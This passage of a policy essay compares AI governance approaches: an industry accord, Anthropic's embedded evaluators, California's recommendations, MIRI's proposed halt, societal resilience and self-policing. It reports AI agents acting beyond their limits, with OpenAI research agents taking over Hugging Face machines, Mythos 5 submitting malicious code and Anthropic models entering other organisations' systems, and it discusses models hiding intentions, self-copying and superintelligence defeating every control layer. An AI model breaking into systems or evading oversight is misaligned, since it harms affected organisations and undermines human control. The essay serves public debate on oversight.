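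Money could solve part of the problem. A levy on developers could easily cover the $2.4 million a year needed to pay six evaluators $400,000 each. Banning evaluators from joining a company for two years after evaluating it would slow the movement of staff from evaluators to developers, though it might also put off some good candidates.

The objection is strongest against voluntary commitments and weaker against the November principles, because Amodei is asking for legislation that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Companies will inevitably contribute to such laws, since they know the most about their models. But legislators should get the details, especially the threshold at which a duty begins and the evidence an official needs before acting, from people with no stake in the outcome.

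### Missing layers and overlapping control

Independent evaluation is the best-developed layer in all three packages, perhaps because it requires the least from companies. None of the three includes compute licences, which would let outsiders refuse permission, or facility checks, which would let them inspect. MIRI's draft treaty includes both.

None of the packages specifically limits self-copying, although this gap would be the easiest to fill. California could require developers to include caps on outbound data and a count of running copies in the containment plans they would have to write. None of the packages has an expiry date either. This does little harm in a voluntary accord, but a state power to shut down models should have one.

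Adopting all three packages would add less protection than three different layers would, because they would mostly provide the same one. They might also use the same evaluator. METR already works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so it would be an obvious candidate for the accord's outside audits and for a Californian licence. If its tests missed a dangerous ability, that ability could go undetected under all three packages. Somani and colleagues also found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders.

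In each package, one organisation would control several layers that are supposed to be separate:

- **Under the accord**, a company runs the controls, checks them and appoints the directors or puts them forward. Unless someone else chooses the auditor, it controls the remaining level as well.
- **Under Anthropic's voluntary arrangement**, the company builds the models, invites the evaluators, can redact some of their findings and can end their access.
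- **Under California's recommendations**, the state would write the standards, license the auditors, perhaps assign them, receive the incident reports and order shutdowns.

California's arrangement is better because its officials have no products to sell. But a governor who feared that a large employer would leave the state could weaken all five functions at once. The state could reduce this danger by giving the licensing of auditors to a board whose members serve fixed terms.

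Auditors may also hesitate to criticise. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure, which is a good reason to do it even if the legislature rejects the more controversial recommendations.

### Halting development

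MIRI thinks layering is the wrong strategy for superintelligence and wants an international halt. Layering works best when people survive a failure and repair the layer that failed, as OpenAI has been doing since July. A superintelligent system might defeat every layer on its first attempt and leave nobody able to repair them.

MIRI thinks developing safe superintelligence could take decades, and small risks also add up over that time. If a layered system had a 1% chance each year of allowing an irreversible disaster, the chance over 30 years would be 26%. Evaluation would also be easier under a halt, because inspectors would mainly have to establish how much computing a site had done, rather than whether a model was hiding its intentions.

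MIRI's researchers concede that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' technological lead, risking leaks of sensitive information, and creating some openings for authoritarian power. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the risks of a race. Amodei disagrees, calling a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill than to MIRI's treaty, because the bill would stop only American developers.

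A halt would also need layers, including chip registers, inspectors and whistleblowers. If these failed, a country that cheated might be the only one still developing frontier AI.

Evidence would favour a halt if it showed both that capable models regularly defeat well-separated layers in realistic drills, even after engineers repair the layers, and that rival governments can check each other. Governments might demonstrate the second, for example, by exchanging chip records that match each side's own estimates to within a fraction of a per cent. The first finding alone would show that a halt was desirable, but not that it could work.

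### Building society's resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend almost the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. That would give society time to adapt, and they think governments should concentrate on helping it withstand attacks and accidents.

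Narayanan and Kapoor's approach puts defences close to the potential victim. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud, but an email filter can check where the links lead, and it works regardless of which model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting who may build powerful AI. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, creating single points of failure.

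The events of July partly support the case for resilience, because Hugging Face locked out the last agents itself and an open-source maintainer refused the malicious code from Mythos 5. Resilience is also the only one of these strategies that helps much against open models already in circulation. Somani and colleagues note that people can run and modify such models with little oversight.

However, the slow adoption of AI does not protect anyone from agents inside a developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted it. The July agents took over Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Defenders would have to detect intrusions about 18 times faster just to notice such an attack by the time it had succeeded. Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could also be too large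 for even a well-prepared society to absorb.

The case for relying mainly on resilience would become much stronger if detection times fell from days to minutes and the damage from incidents stayed flat while models improved. It would also be stronger if open models caught up with closed ones so quickly that controls on developers delayed the spread of new capabilities by only a few weeks. Until then, resilience and layering conflict mainly over licensing, since incident reports, backup suppliers and better-secured devices belong in both strategies.

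### Leaving companies to police themselves

The best argument for self-policing is that companies can act faster than legislators. Anthropic's embedded evaluators started work about a month after Amodei promised them, while California's experts needed two months to produce recommendations. OpenAI also paused important research twice without being ordered to. Engineers who know a system can choose a narrower remedy than an official could, and they can change a bad rule within days.

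Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of some safety measure, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the measure. Customers can have a similar effect. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

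This mechanism probably works for measures that recruits and customers can see. It is weaker when a company ignores an alarm or redacts a finding, because nobody outside the company knows about it. Large financial incentives also work against it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. A voluntary accord also does not bind developers that haven't signed it, such as SSI.

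The evidence on disclosure is mixed. Anthropic found and published four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, but Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Self-policing would deserve more trust if companies regularly disclosed serious incidents before victims did, and if one of them delayed a profitable release because an outside evaluator objected, without pressure from a recent scandal. Mandatory reporting would be the most reliable way to learn whether companies disclose incidents before victims do, so even a government that prefers self-policing has a reason to require it.
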